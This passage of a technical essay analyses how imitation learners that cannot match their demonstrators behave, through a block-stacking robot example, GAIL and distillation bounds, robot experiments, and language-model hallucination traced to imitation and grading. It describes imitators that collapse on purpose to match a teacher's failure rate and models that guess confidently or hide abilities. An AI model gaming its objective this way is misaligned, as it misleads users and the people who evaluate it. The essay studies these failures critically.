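In the driving example, training misses a good copy that exists, but the block-stacking robot has no good copy to find, at least as these distances measure it. Its smallest possible squared Hellinger distance from the person is 2 − 2√0.05, or about 1.55, which it reaches by failing every time. The distance itself is the square root, about 1.25. Since the person succeeds 95% of the time, the bound guarantees the robot a success rate of at least 0.95 − 1.25, which is below zero.

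STILE's bound is no better. The smallest L1 distance the robot can achieve is 1.9. A trial of block stacking is a single decision, so 1/(1 − γ) is 1 and the bound allows a shortfall of up to 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Foster and colleagues also proved a version of their result for imperfect copies, but it uses the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite whenever the demonstrator does something the imitator never does.

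The same calculation works for any imitator that can choose freely among the behaviours it can produce. If Z is the probability that the demonstrator does something the imitator can also do, the smallest squared Hellinger distance between them is 2 − 2√Z. Even if the demonstrator never fails, the lower bound on the imitator's quality is above zero only if Z is more than a quarter.

A sharper proof can't make the guarantee useful as long as it has to cover every measure of quality. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the largest possible drop in quality, over all measures from 0 to 1, equals the total variation distance. For the robot this is again 0.95, whether it fails 5% of the time or every time. The drop is this large on a measure that gives a point for a quick stack and nothing for a slow one, because every robot scores zero on it. The worst-case guarantee is therefore the same for both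 robots, even though, if any finished pile earns a point, the robot that fails 5% of the time does as well as the person and the one that always fails scores zero.

Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether measuring the mismatch another way would give useful guarantees when the mismatch is large. They doubt that it is realistic to assume small mismatches when training language models.

An imitator can perform well even when its guarantee is empty. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares, on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the language model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller model trained to imitate it. The lengths of their answers alone put the total variation distance at 30% or more, yet their success rates differed by only about 5.5 percentage points. Much of the difference between two sets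 of answers is in wording and style, which don't affect correctness.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a result for a setting close to the block-stacking case. Their demonstrator is always right, but the student can produce only one in every C of its answers. The student can produce a wrong answer just as easily, and it can only guess until a recording shows it which answer is right. Any method that learns only from recordings therefore needs a number of recordings proportional to C.

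In their example, collecting more demonstrations helps, because whatever the demonstrator shows from the overlap is correct. For the robot, C is infinite, and further recordings of the person only add more movements that make it collapse when it copies them.

### Guarantees that depend on rewards

An imitator that cannot match the demonstrator might still earn as much reward by behaving differently. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first use a theorem by Jia and colleagues to show that this is hard in general. In the worst case, an algorithm choosing among C policies needs a number of queries proportional to C, either to the demonstrator or to a simulator, to find a policy close to the best. C can be as large as 2^H for a task of H steps, which is about a billion when H is 30. The algorithm can do little better than try the policies one at a time, even if the demonstrator reveals how much reward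 each action would lead to.

They then propose a condition, called reward-agnostic policy completeness, that rules out such cases. In the situations that the demonstrator visits, the best conceivable action would improve on the imitator's current policy by some amount under a given reward function, and the best policy available to the imitator may improve on it by less. The completeness error is the largest difference between these two improvements, over every current policy the imitator could have and every reward function under consideration. It can be zero even if the imitator never acts as the demonstrator does.

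The GUITAR algorithm alternates between updating a reward function to distinguish the demonstrator from the imitator and training the imitator to improve on that reward. Training starts the imitator from situations in the demonstrations or in other recordings. With unlimited demonstrations and a task of H steps, the imitator's shortfall is at most H times the completeness error, plus terms that shrink with more training.

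How much this guarantees depends on which rewards are considered. If the only reward is a point for any finished pile, a slow stack earns as much as a quick one, so the completeness error is zero and the robot should succeed about as often as the person. But with only one possible reward, the demonstrations no longer matter and the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. If we add a reward that counts only quick stacks, the best conceivable action earns a point and the best available one earns nothing, so the error is 1 and the guarantee is empty. GUITAR scores each robot by the reward on which it falls furthest behind the person. That is now always the reward for quick stacks, on which all the robots tie, including the one that always fails.

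Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, relax a different requirement by having the imitator represent only the demonstrator's value function, not its policy. The value function gives the total reward to expect after each action if the demonstrator takes over from there. A small network may be able to represent it even if the policy is too complicated. The imitator has to ask the demonstrator what to do in situations the imitator itself reaches, and the researchers prove that recordings alone are not enough in general. The theorem assumes that the imitator and the demonstrator choose from the same list of actions, so it can apply when the imitator's network is too small but not when its arm is too slow.

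Zhang and colleagues study a similar arrangement for language models, in which the student writes answers and the training signal is how likely the teacher would have been to write each one. They express this signal as α times the true reward plus a remainder, where α is positive. The student is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best available policy if the remainder gives little advantage to worse policies that score well on the signal.

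The block-stacking robot fails this test. The person's probability is 0.05 for a collapse and zero for a slow stack, while the reward is 0 for a collapse and 1 for a slow stack. If the signal is the probability itself, the remainder is higher for the collapse by α + 0.05. The guaranteed success rate is then at most 1 − (α + 0.05)/α = −0.05/α, which is negative for every α.

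## What happens to trained agents that cannot match their teacher?

Christiano's block-stacking example predicts that an imitator that could do the task in its own way will instead reproduce its teacher's failures, and will fail more often than the teacher. Researchers have trained many agents that cannot match their teachers, and these agents often do badly, but usually for other reasons. Some blend several good actions into a bad policy, and some lose the signal that was guiding their training.

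### Teachers who know more than the student

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game called Poisoned Doors, in which a student faces four doors. Door 1 always gives 1 point but opens only with a ten-digit code, which the student has to find by trial and error. The other three need no code. One of them, chosen at random each game, gives 2 points, and the other two each take away 2. The teacher knows which door is good and always opens it, so it earns 2 points every time. The student doesn't know, so the best it can do is learn the code and earn 1 point every time.

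A student that imitates the teacher never tries door 1, because the teacher never does. The teacher opens doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often, with no pattern the student can see, so the student learns to pick one at random. It wins 2 points in a third of its games and loses 2 points in the rest, for an average of −2/3. With N doors the average is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as N grows, although using the code to open door 1 would earn 1 point.

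This student loses points in two games out of three, while the teacher never loses any, because the student does not know the hidden fact that the teacher uses to choose a door. By the measures we applied to the block-stacking robot, the student is still a perfect copy, because it opens each door exactly as often as the teacher does.

Weihs and colleagues trained agents on the four-door game and, for each method, estimated the score of the best of ten agents trained with different settings. Four versions of pure imitation scored between −0.59 and −0.62, slightly above −0.67, probably because picking the best of ten favours lucky agents. GAIL, the adversarial method, scored −0.09. Reinforcement learning from the reward alone scored 0, which is what an agent earns by choosing door 1 and entering a wrong code. Only one of the 59,049 possible codes works. A method that weighs imitation against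 the reward scored 1, the maximum.

Behind these results is an effect that Weihs and colleagues call policy averaging. They prove that if a student can represent any policy based on what it observes, likelihood training leads it to

π_student(o) = E[ π_teacher(s) | the student observes o ]

For each observation o, the student's policy is the average of the teacher's policies over all the situations s that look like o to the student, weighted by how often each comes up in training. The student has to act the same way in all situations that look alike to it, so its loss depends on the teacher only through that average and is smallest when the student's policy equals the average. In Poisoned Doors, three situations look alike to the student, and the teacher is certain about a different door in each, so the student picks each door with probability one third.

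Averaging can also waste time without doing any other damage. In a gridworld called Lighthouse, an agent starts in the middle of a line from −N to N, with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only a few squares in each direction, but remembers where it has been. A sensible student would choose a direction, walk until it could see the end of the line, and turn back if the goal wasn't there. But the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so a student that imitates it steps at random until one end comes into view. If N is 10 and the student can see one square each way, the sensible student needs 19 steps on average and the imitator needs 91.

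Weihs and colleagues trained agents on a two-dimensional version, using teachers that performed as well as possible for a given range of sight. The students did nearly as well as their own sight allowed when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, and much worse when it could see even slightly further. A lack of capacity doesn't explain the drop, because the student's network could represent any policy based on its observations. However, the largest gaps in sight didn't always give the worst results, and some students failed even with an equally short-sighted teacher. When both could see five squares, only 13 of 25 training runs came within 5% of the best possible performance.

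Another set of tasks is closer to the block-stacking example. The agent has to cross a dark maze and can press a switch to turn on the lights. Pressing the switch is sensible for the student, like stacking slowly, but the teacher never does it because it follows the shortest path whether the lights are on or off. In a maze of walls that was always lit, the best pure imitation scored 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.11 in a dark maze of the same size. In mazes with lava, where one wrong step ends the attempt, the score fell from 0.88 when lit to 0 in the dark, although the dark maze was smaller. These teachers had no failures for the students to copy. In the dark, the students learned an average of directions that fitted different mazes.

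Weihs and colleagues also tested teachers that began to act at random as soon as they got close to the goal. Pure imitation scored 0.05 among the walls and 0.02 in the lava. These agents did copy bad behaviour, but a perfect copy of such a teacher would also have acted at random near the goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether being unable to match the teacher makes failures more common.

Pure imitation also did worse than reinforcement learning in a realistic simulated home, where the agent had to find a named object using its camera. The teacher knew the whole floor plan and took the shortest path. Imitators found the object in 13.6% of trials, compared with 31.6% for agents trained on the reward alone. When the agent was told the coordinates of its destination, the two methods performed almost equally well, at 76.7% and 79.0% respectively. This may be because finding an object requires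 searching, which a teacher that knows the floor plan never has to demonstrate.

### Distinguishers that find an easy clue

Adversarial imitation can also fail because the imitator's reward comes from a distinguisher, which may rely on features irrelevant to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms to lift a block, stack blocks, stack a banana and insert a block. People recorded 100 demonstrations of each task by steering the simulated arm with a hand controller, so the arm could physically make every movement in the recordings. Behaviour cloning partly learned to lift and failed at the other tasks. Standard GAIL learned, at best, only to lift.

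The distinguisher saw camera images and had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations, so it could tell that any attempt with a different starting layout was the imitator's. Żołna and colleagues explain that this problem gets worse as the imitator improves. At first the distinguisher can recognise the imitator by its clumsy movements. Once the movements look human, only irrelevant clues are left, such as the blocks' starting positions, which the imitator cannot control.

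To test this, the researchers added two extra blocks that were irrelevant to the lifting task. They scored each agent by the number of time steps, out of 200, in which the task was complete. A version of GAIL that cuts successful attempts short, so that they don't push the distinguisher towards irrelevant clues, scored about 165 without the extra blocks and about 30 with them. It did much better when its training attempts started from block positions in the demonstrations, which made the memorised positions useless as a clue. The distinguisher also classified 25 new human demonstrations as the imitator's, because their block arrangements were not in its training data.

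A repair called TRAIL uses the first ten frames of each recording. Almost nothing has happened by then, so any difference between the human's frames and the imitator's must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the distinguisher sorts at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses its objective on them, so the distinguisher unlearns whatever clue it was using. TRAIL scored about 180 with the extra blocks, and it matched the human demonstrators on all four of the original tasks. It also needed random distortions of the camera images during training. Without them, it scored about 10 with the extra blocks.

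Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, found the same weakness in simulated walking robots. They penalised the distinguisher for relying on clues that hold in only some of the data. For a four-legged robot, this raised GAIL's average score from 2,163 to 4,291, almost equal to the teacher's 4,304, though scores varied widely. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the score rose from 942 to 2,353, still far below the teacher's 9,019.

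The agents in these experiments lost their training signal because good and bad attempts earned almost the same reward. The block-stacking robot, by contrast, still earns more for a collapse than for a slow stack, because its speed distinguishes it from a human only when it succeeds.

If the distinguisher had memorised the block positions, it would also identify the robot's collapses, so the robot would gain nothing by failing on purpose. TRAIL would remove that clue but not hide the robot's speed, which shows only once the arm moves. Repairing the distinguisher with TRAIL could therefore restore the incentive to fail.

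### Routes the student cannot take

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, whose theorems cover imitators that cannot match their teacher, also ran experiments with simulated robots. In one of their experiments, a four-legged robot called an ant had to get through a U-shaped maze. The teacher took the top hallway. In the student's maze, a barrier blocked that hallway near the start, but a bottom hallway was open. The two routes shared little more than the start and the goal. The teacher could score 1.0 and the student at most 0.9.

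A maze experiment compared behaviour cloning with three interactive methods, which differ in where the student begins its practice attempts. In MM, the student always begins at the start of the maze. In FILTER, it begins from places the teacher visited, and in GUITAR, from places visited by another agent that had already learned the bottom route. Of the three interactive methods, only GUITAR solved the maze. The FILTER student practised the end of a route it could never begin, and the MM student had to discover the bottom route from scratch. The behaviour-cloned agents also did poorly, presumably because they tried to walk through the barrier.

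The teacher in this experiment always had a good route, so the failed students were not copying failures. The interactive students came closest to losing their training signal, because the learned reward could not help an agent that rarely got near the goal. GUITAR had the advantage of recordings from an agent that could already do the task.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also limited the distinguisher's input to how far the ant had travelled from left to right, leaving out which hallway it was in. They reasoned that the route could differ as long as the ant finished the maze. With the ant's full position as input, the distinguisher could have penalised the student for taking the only open route. The equivalent in the block-stacking example would be to leave the clock out of the distinguisher's input.

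In a milder version of the test, the student's attempt ended after 50 steps, before it could reach the second half of the maze. GUITAR still learned faster than FILTER, but by a smaller margin. The researchers then gave the student a different body from the teacher's. For the ant, they made the leg segments 38% larger and shifted the range of the joints by 10 degrees. GUITAR again learned faster than MM, and behaviour cloning again did poorly. FILTER could not run because the new body cannot be placed in the teacher's poses.

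### Robots that learn from human hands

Real robots have the same trouble imitating people. In *X-Diffusion*, Pace, Dan and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm five tasks, including closing a drawer and hanging a mug on a rack. For each task they had 5 demonstrations by the robot and 100 by people using one hand. A person can pick up a plate by sliding their fingers underneath it, but a robot with a two-fingered gripper does better to push the plate along the table. When the researchers trained on all the recordings together, the robot sometimes attempted human grasps that it could not perform. Adding the human recordings this way gave little or no improvement over using the 5 robot demonstrations alone, and some methods did worse.

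X-Diffusion keeps the human recordings but learns only the rough shape of a movement from the ones that don't suit the robot. Its policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a precise movement is left. A distinguisher estimates whether each human movement, with varying amounts of noise added, is a robot's or a human's. Training uses the movement only at noise levels where the distinguisher rates it at least as likely to be a robot's as a human's. A human grasp from above, which the robot can copy, still looks like a robot's with little noise, so it teaches fine detail. A grasp from the side needs much more noise, so it teaches only the general direction. The method raised average success by 16% over training on everything, and also over deleting unsuitable recordings by hand. Each method had only 10 trials per task, so the exact figure is uncertain.

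The human grasps in these recordings worked, but the robot failed because it copied grasps that its gripper could not perform. The block-stacking robot failed in the same way when it hurried to match the person's speed and dropped the pile nine times out of ten.

Speed alone can have the same effect. People steer robots slowly, so engineers often speed up the recordings before training on them. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (2026) reports that recent methods reach two to three times the original speed before success collapses. It traces the collapse to the robot's controller, which can move the arm only a certain distance in each time step. The more of the sped-up commands exceed that distance, the closer training gets to collapse. The paper's method keeps every command within the limit and reaches 1.25 to 1.89 times the human operators' speed.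 *EgoSpeedUp* (2026) also successfully speeds up slow recordings, by matching each phase of a task to the pace of people who do it with their own hands.

When people demonstrate with a gripper mounted on their own hand, the robot may be unable to perform the same motions, and policies trained on them can be unstable, according to *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026). A more human-like robot hand may not help much. *ImMimic* (2025) compared several robot hands and found that the more human-like ones did not produce actions closer to the human demonstrations.

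### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test the block-stacking prediction directly. Such a test would need a teacher that sometimes fails. The student must be able to copy the failures but not the successes, and must also be able to succeed in a way the teacher never uses. Each of the studies above lacks at least one of these. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) describes a test on three simulated tasks, such as opening a door, that varies the teacher's speed by making parts of a recording up to ten times faster or six times slower. But it doesn't mix successful recordings with failed ones.

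Researchers could easily run the experiment in simulation by limiting the speed of an arm, recording a fast teacher that drops the pile in 5% of trials, and counting how often the trained student drops it. A high failure rate could mean that the student is copying the teacher's failures or that it drops the pile because it is hurrying. To find out which, the researchers could train a second student on the same recordings with the failures deleted. The second student should drop the pile less often if the first is copying failures, but about as often if both are hurrying.

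## Do language models guess because the people they copy knew more?

Language models are closer to the block-stacking case than the robots in published experiments are, because the people who write their training text often know things that the models don't. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

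Suppose the demonstrators know everyone's birthday and always state it. A model that has never come across a particular person's birthday can guess a date or say "I don't know". A guess matches the demonstrator's answer one time in 365 and "I don't know" never does, so guessing gives a higher match probability. It also gives a lower forward KL divergence. Because the demonstrator is certain of the date, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that date. This is ln 365, or about 5.9, if the model spreads its probability evenly over the year, and infinite if the model always says "I don't know". If the model says "I don't know" half the time and otherwise guesses, the divergence is about 6.6, and it rises as the model declines to answer more often.

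"I don't know" corresponds to the slow stack here, since it is the answer we want and the demonstrators never give it. The guess, however, is more like the behavior of the robot that hurries than that of the robot that fails on purpose, because these demonstrators made no mistakes to copy. The model states a date as they do, but it lacks their knowledge, so it is wrong 364 times in 365.

Under likelihood training, a few admissions of ignorance in the data don't stop the model from guessing. Suppose the demonstrators write "I don't know" for 1% of people, and nothing in the question shows which ones. The best copy under forward KL then says "I don't know" 1% of the time, regardless of how often the model itself doesn't know the answer. The best copy under match probability never guesses, because "I don't know" matches the demonstrators 1% of the time and any single date only 0.27%. This holds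 whenever the demonstrators admit ignorance more than once in 366 questions.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied this reasoning to chatbots in a 2023 talk on truthfulness, reported by The Decoder. He described a language model as holding a kind of graph of facts from pre-training, its first round of training, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. His example was a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. Fine-tuning on the answer, *Solo*, teaches the model to report what it knows if the graph contains that fact, but to produce an answer it has no basis for if it doesn't. The people writing the examples can't tell whether the model knows the answer.

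Gao (2021) had already made a more general version of the argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model that can't see what the human knew averages over the possibilities, as the students in Poisoned Doors did. Sampling an action from that average is equivalent to guessing the missing fact and then acting as confidently as the human who knew it. The model also asks for clarification only as often as the human did. Gao worries most that nothing signals the failure, since a developer who forgets to supply some context still gets a fluent answer.

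A model can also be more capable than the people it imitates. If it is better at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators, for example, it will still use a calculator as often as they did. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it wastes effort and can hide the model's abilities.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's case and made explicit that it depends on the model learning a general habit of giving confident answers to questions whose answers it doesn't know. If the model simply memorises the answer to each such training question, little harm is done. A reader replied that if developers adjust all of a model's weights, fine-tuning may just add the fact to what the model knows, as pre-training does. Experiments are needed to settle which of these happens.

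### Teaching a model facts it doesn't have

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, and 36% of the facts were unknown. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each set, and tested the resulting models on facts that were in none of the training sets.

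After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model did best on held-out questions, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and its accuracy on the test questions had dropped, by more when more of the training facts were unknown. In a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to all the runs, in which learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that weren't in the training data, so training on where places are could worsen answers about who founded what.

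This is good evidence that training on unknown facts causes errors, but only partial evidence for Schulman's account of why. The birthday argument concerns a model that lacks the answer and should say so, whereas many of these errors were on facts the model had previously got right. On questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning, the model trained on unknown facts scored 95.6% at its best point and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

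The cause could instead be interference between new facts and old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model could make that kind of error without learning a general habit of guessing.

Two other results fit Schulman's account better. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", extra training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. They also cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model, given a question it couldn't answer, produced the kind of response that its training data paired with unknown questions. We would expect this if the model copies whatever its demonstrators wrote for questions it couldn't answer.

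Gekhman and colleagues used one model and short answers, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies that found the same effect in longer texts and in instruction data.

### Guessing that starts in pre-training

Kalai and colleagues trace the problem further back, to pre-training, which they prove would produce hallucinations even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their argument uses an idea from Alan Turing, that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, roughly 20% of the birthdays in fresh text will belong to people the model has never read about. A model that predicts text well has to give those birthdays about 20% of the probability. But it cannot tell which dates are right, so nearly all the birthdays it generates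 for those people are false.

Written out, the error rate is at least

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts seen once, E is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a billion examples, the second and third terms together come to about one percentage point. A well-calibrated model therefore gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong if s is 20%.

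Imitation affects the bound through its last term, δ. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the rate at which the loss would change if the model scaled its more confident probabilities up or down. Likelihood training reduces the loss until no such change helps, which pushes δ towards zero. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ and predicts text very badly. The bound still holds if the training text contains some admissions of ignorance, as in the 1% example above.

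This is the strongest mathematical support for the idea that language models guess because they copy people. But it applies only to facts that follow no pattern, and only to models that have had no further training after pre-training.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Chatbots go through a good deal of training after that, some of it meant to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that they still guess because of how they are tested. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are also training them to guess. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

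Under this grading, a guessed birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, the same numbers as the match probabilities at the start of this section. Grading against an answer key therefore encourages guessing, as does imitating a demonstrator who always states the answer. We can't tell from a finished chatbot's wrong date which of the two caused it.

Overconfidence in a model's probabilities seems to develop after it learns to imitate. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that its stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions were accurate after pre-training and much less so after reinforcement learning. A pure imitator of the birthday demonstrators would give each date a probability of 1/365, which accurately reflects its ignorance, even though any date it writes down looks confident. Kalai and colleagues didn't train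 models under different grading rules, so their work doesn't show how much of the guessing is due to grading.

A reader of Goldberg's post pointed out a more awkward finding from the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Models fine-tuned on human-written answers hallucinated less than the base models, and also less than models trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another reader replied that the second gap appeared only in the largest model. The first comparison does little to weaken the birthday argument, because the base model also imitates humans. The second counts against the idea that reward training cures guessing by itself.

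### Copying a stronger model

Schulman predicted in his talk that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more. Many groups were training models this way in 2023 because it was a cheap way to build a chatbot. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that the imitators picked up ChatGPT's style, persona and readiness to follow instructions, but fell well short of it in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid human raters had trouble seeing the difference, so they were checking the qualities that the imitators could copy.

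Developers now routinely distil large models into small ones, training the student on the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. This lets them choose between forward and reverse KL, which have different effects on a student that can't match the teacher.

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that under forward KL, once training has settled,

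student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(teacher‖student)

on average over the training data. In the birthday example the teacher's entropy is zero and the divergence is 5.9, so the student's entropy is also 5.9, which is what a uniform guess over 365 dates gives. A student that can't match its teacher under forward KL is left more uncertain than the teacher. The user doesn't see that uncertainty, because the student still writes a single date.

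Reverse KL usually makes the student's distribution narrower than the teacher's. Zucchet and Linderman found the opposite in a toy model when the gap between the student and teacher was too large, but they didn't see this reversal on average in their language model experiments.

Reverse KL favours narrower distributions, but it can make the student more honest if the teacher gives some probability to "I don't know". Suppose the teacher knows every birthday and gives 98% to the right date, 1% to "I don't know" and 1% to the 364 wrong dates together. The student knows no birthdays, so it has to use the same probabilities for everybody. Under forward KL, its best choice is the average of the teacher's probabilities, so it says "I don't know" 1% of the time. Under reverse KL, its best choice is proportional to their geometric mean, and it says "I don't know" 49% of the time. If the teacher gives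 the wrong dates only 0.1% in total, keeps "I don't know" at 1% and gives the rest to the right date, the student says "I don't know" 91% of the time. This happens because reverse KL heavily penalises answers that the teacher makes very unlikely, and the teacher gives each wrong date far less probability than "I don't know". But if the teacher gives "I don't know" no probability, like the original demonstrators, the penalty for saying it is again infinite.

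A student can also learn the missing facts, but reverse KL is worse for this. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used invented facts to separate knowledge from skill. Each fact was a random table that turned two digits into a third, so a model could only memorise it. The skill was combining results from several tables in a branching order. Teachers had either extra tables or the extra skill. Each student wrote its own answers and was trained with reverse KL to bring its probabilities at each step closer to the teacher's.

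Averaged over four models, students of the skilled teacher solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the better-informed teacher answered only 13.1% of single questions about the new tables, and 0.5% of questions that chained several of them together. Students learned the facts much better with forward KL. Reverse KL barely penalises a student for almost never producing the right answer, so the student gets almost no push towards it.

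The students here had the same architecture as their teachers and could have stored the tables, so the failure came from the training, not from a lack of capacity.

According to *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), teacher models trained with rewards for correct answers can become overconfident, and distillation can pass this on to their students. The overconfidence leads to hallucination mostly on questions that test knowledge, where extra thinking time can't supply a missing fact. Rewards and imitation can therefore both contribute to guessing in the same model.

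### Copies that beat the people they copy

Imitators sometimes do better than their demonstrators. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to play chess by predicting the moves in recorded games, and found that it sometimes outperformed every player in the data. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, which makes the model choose the moves it predicts are most likely more often than their predicted probabilities.

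Suppose a group of players find the best move in a position 60% of the time, and their mistakes are split equally between two other moves. A model that copies them exactly also finds the best move 60% of the time. Sampling from the model at a temperature of 0.5 means squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, which raises the best move to 82%. At a temperature close to zero, it rises to nearly 100%. Lowering the temperature favours the most common move, which is the best one here because the players' mistakes are split between different moves.

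The gain comes from departing from an exact copy after training. This works only when the imitator can make the good move and that move is more common in the data than any one mistake. If 60% of the players had fallen for the same trap, the same temperature setting would have raised the blunder rate to 82%. A low temperature helps with a famous person's birthday, which many texts state correctly and a few get wrong. It doesn't help with a birthday the model never learned, since all 365 dates are equally likely to the model. It would make the block-stacking robot perform worse, because dropping the pile is the most common thing the robot has learned to do.

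### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly, with questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, so a model that admitted ignorance whenever it didn't know would score zero. In the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%.

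Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, with an accuracy of 68% and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46. That implies about 22 wrong answers in every 100 questions and only about 10 cases where it declined or answered in part, for a hallucination rate of around 70%. The same arithmetic gives Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so it knew less but was wrong far less often.

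All these models first learned to imitate human text and then had further training, including training with rewards, so the figures can't isolate the effect of imitation. But they do show that a model's ignorance alone doesn't determine how often it guesses. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

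## Would a better measure of similarity solve the problem?

KL divergence, match probability and the usual distinguishers treat any two behaviours as either the same or different. On these measures a slow stack is no closer to a quick stack than a collapse is, although anyone watching would say the slow robot had nearly copied the person. In the newsletter thread about the block-stacking robot, the commenter who doubted that the problem was serious suggested that the robot's designers could use the Wasserstein distance, which takes into account how far apart two behaviours are.

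### Charging for distance

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, explain the idea with piles of sand. To turn one pile into another, you have to move sand, and the work depends on how much you move and how far. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another:

W(p, q) = min Σ Γ(x, y) · d(x, y)

Γ(x, y) is the amount of probability moved from behaviour x to behaviour y, and the minimum is over all plans that turn p into q. The ground cost d(x, y) is the distance between the two behaviours, which the designer has to supply. If a person always does x and a robot always does y, the KL divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is d(x, y).

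In the block example, let a again be the robot's failure rate, s the distance from a quick stack to a slow one, and f the distance from a quick stack to a collapse. If a is at least 0.05, the cheapest plan pairs the person's collapses with some of the robot's and turns everything else the robot does into quick stacks. The Wasserstein distance is then

s(1 − a) + f(a − 0.05)

This is a straight line in a, so the best robot is at one end of it. If a slow stack is nearer to a quick stack than a collapse is, the best robot fails 5% of the time. If the collapse is nearer, the best robot always fails. If the two are equally near, every failure rate from 5% to 100% is equally good, as it was for the distinguisher that judged one trial at a time. Failing less than 5% of the time is never best, because some slow stacks then have to be turned into collapses.

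The table compares two ground costs. In the middle column, a slow stack is 1 unit from a quick stack, and a collapse is 10 units from either. In the last column, the distance between two behaviours is the difference in how long they take. Christiano doesn't give the length of a failed trial, so we assume 2 seconds.

| Robot's failure rate a | Collapse far from both kinds of stack | Difference in seconds |
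|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 7.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 6.65 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 9.50 | 0.95 |

With the first choice, the robot stacks slowly 95% of the time, as the commenter expected, and drops the blocks on purpose the other 5%. With the second, it always fails, because a 2-second collapse is closer to a 3-second success than a 10-second success is. The same happens for any collapse that takes less than 10 seconds.

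Comparing durations is worse than using KL in one respect. If the person deletes the failures from the recordings, KL gives collapsing and stacking slowly the same score. But a collapse differs from the person's time by 1 second and a slow stack by 7, so comparing durations favors a robot that always fails, even though the recordings contain no failures.

A designer could add a fixed penalty, in seconds, whenever one of the two trials being compared ends in a finished pile and the other doesn't. If the penalty is more than 6 seconds, a slow stack counts as closer to a quick stack than a collapse does. If the robot can also hurry, succeeding 10% of the time, a collapse has to be at least 11% farther from a quick stack than a slow stack is for slow stacking to remain the better choice. The best robot then hurries in about 6% of trials, which gives it the 5% of failures it needs without staging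 any.

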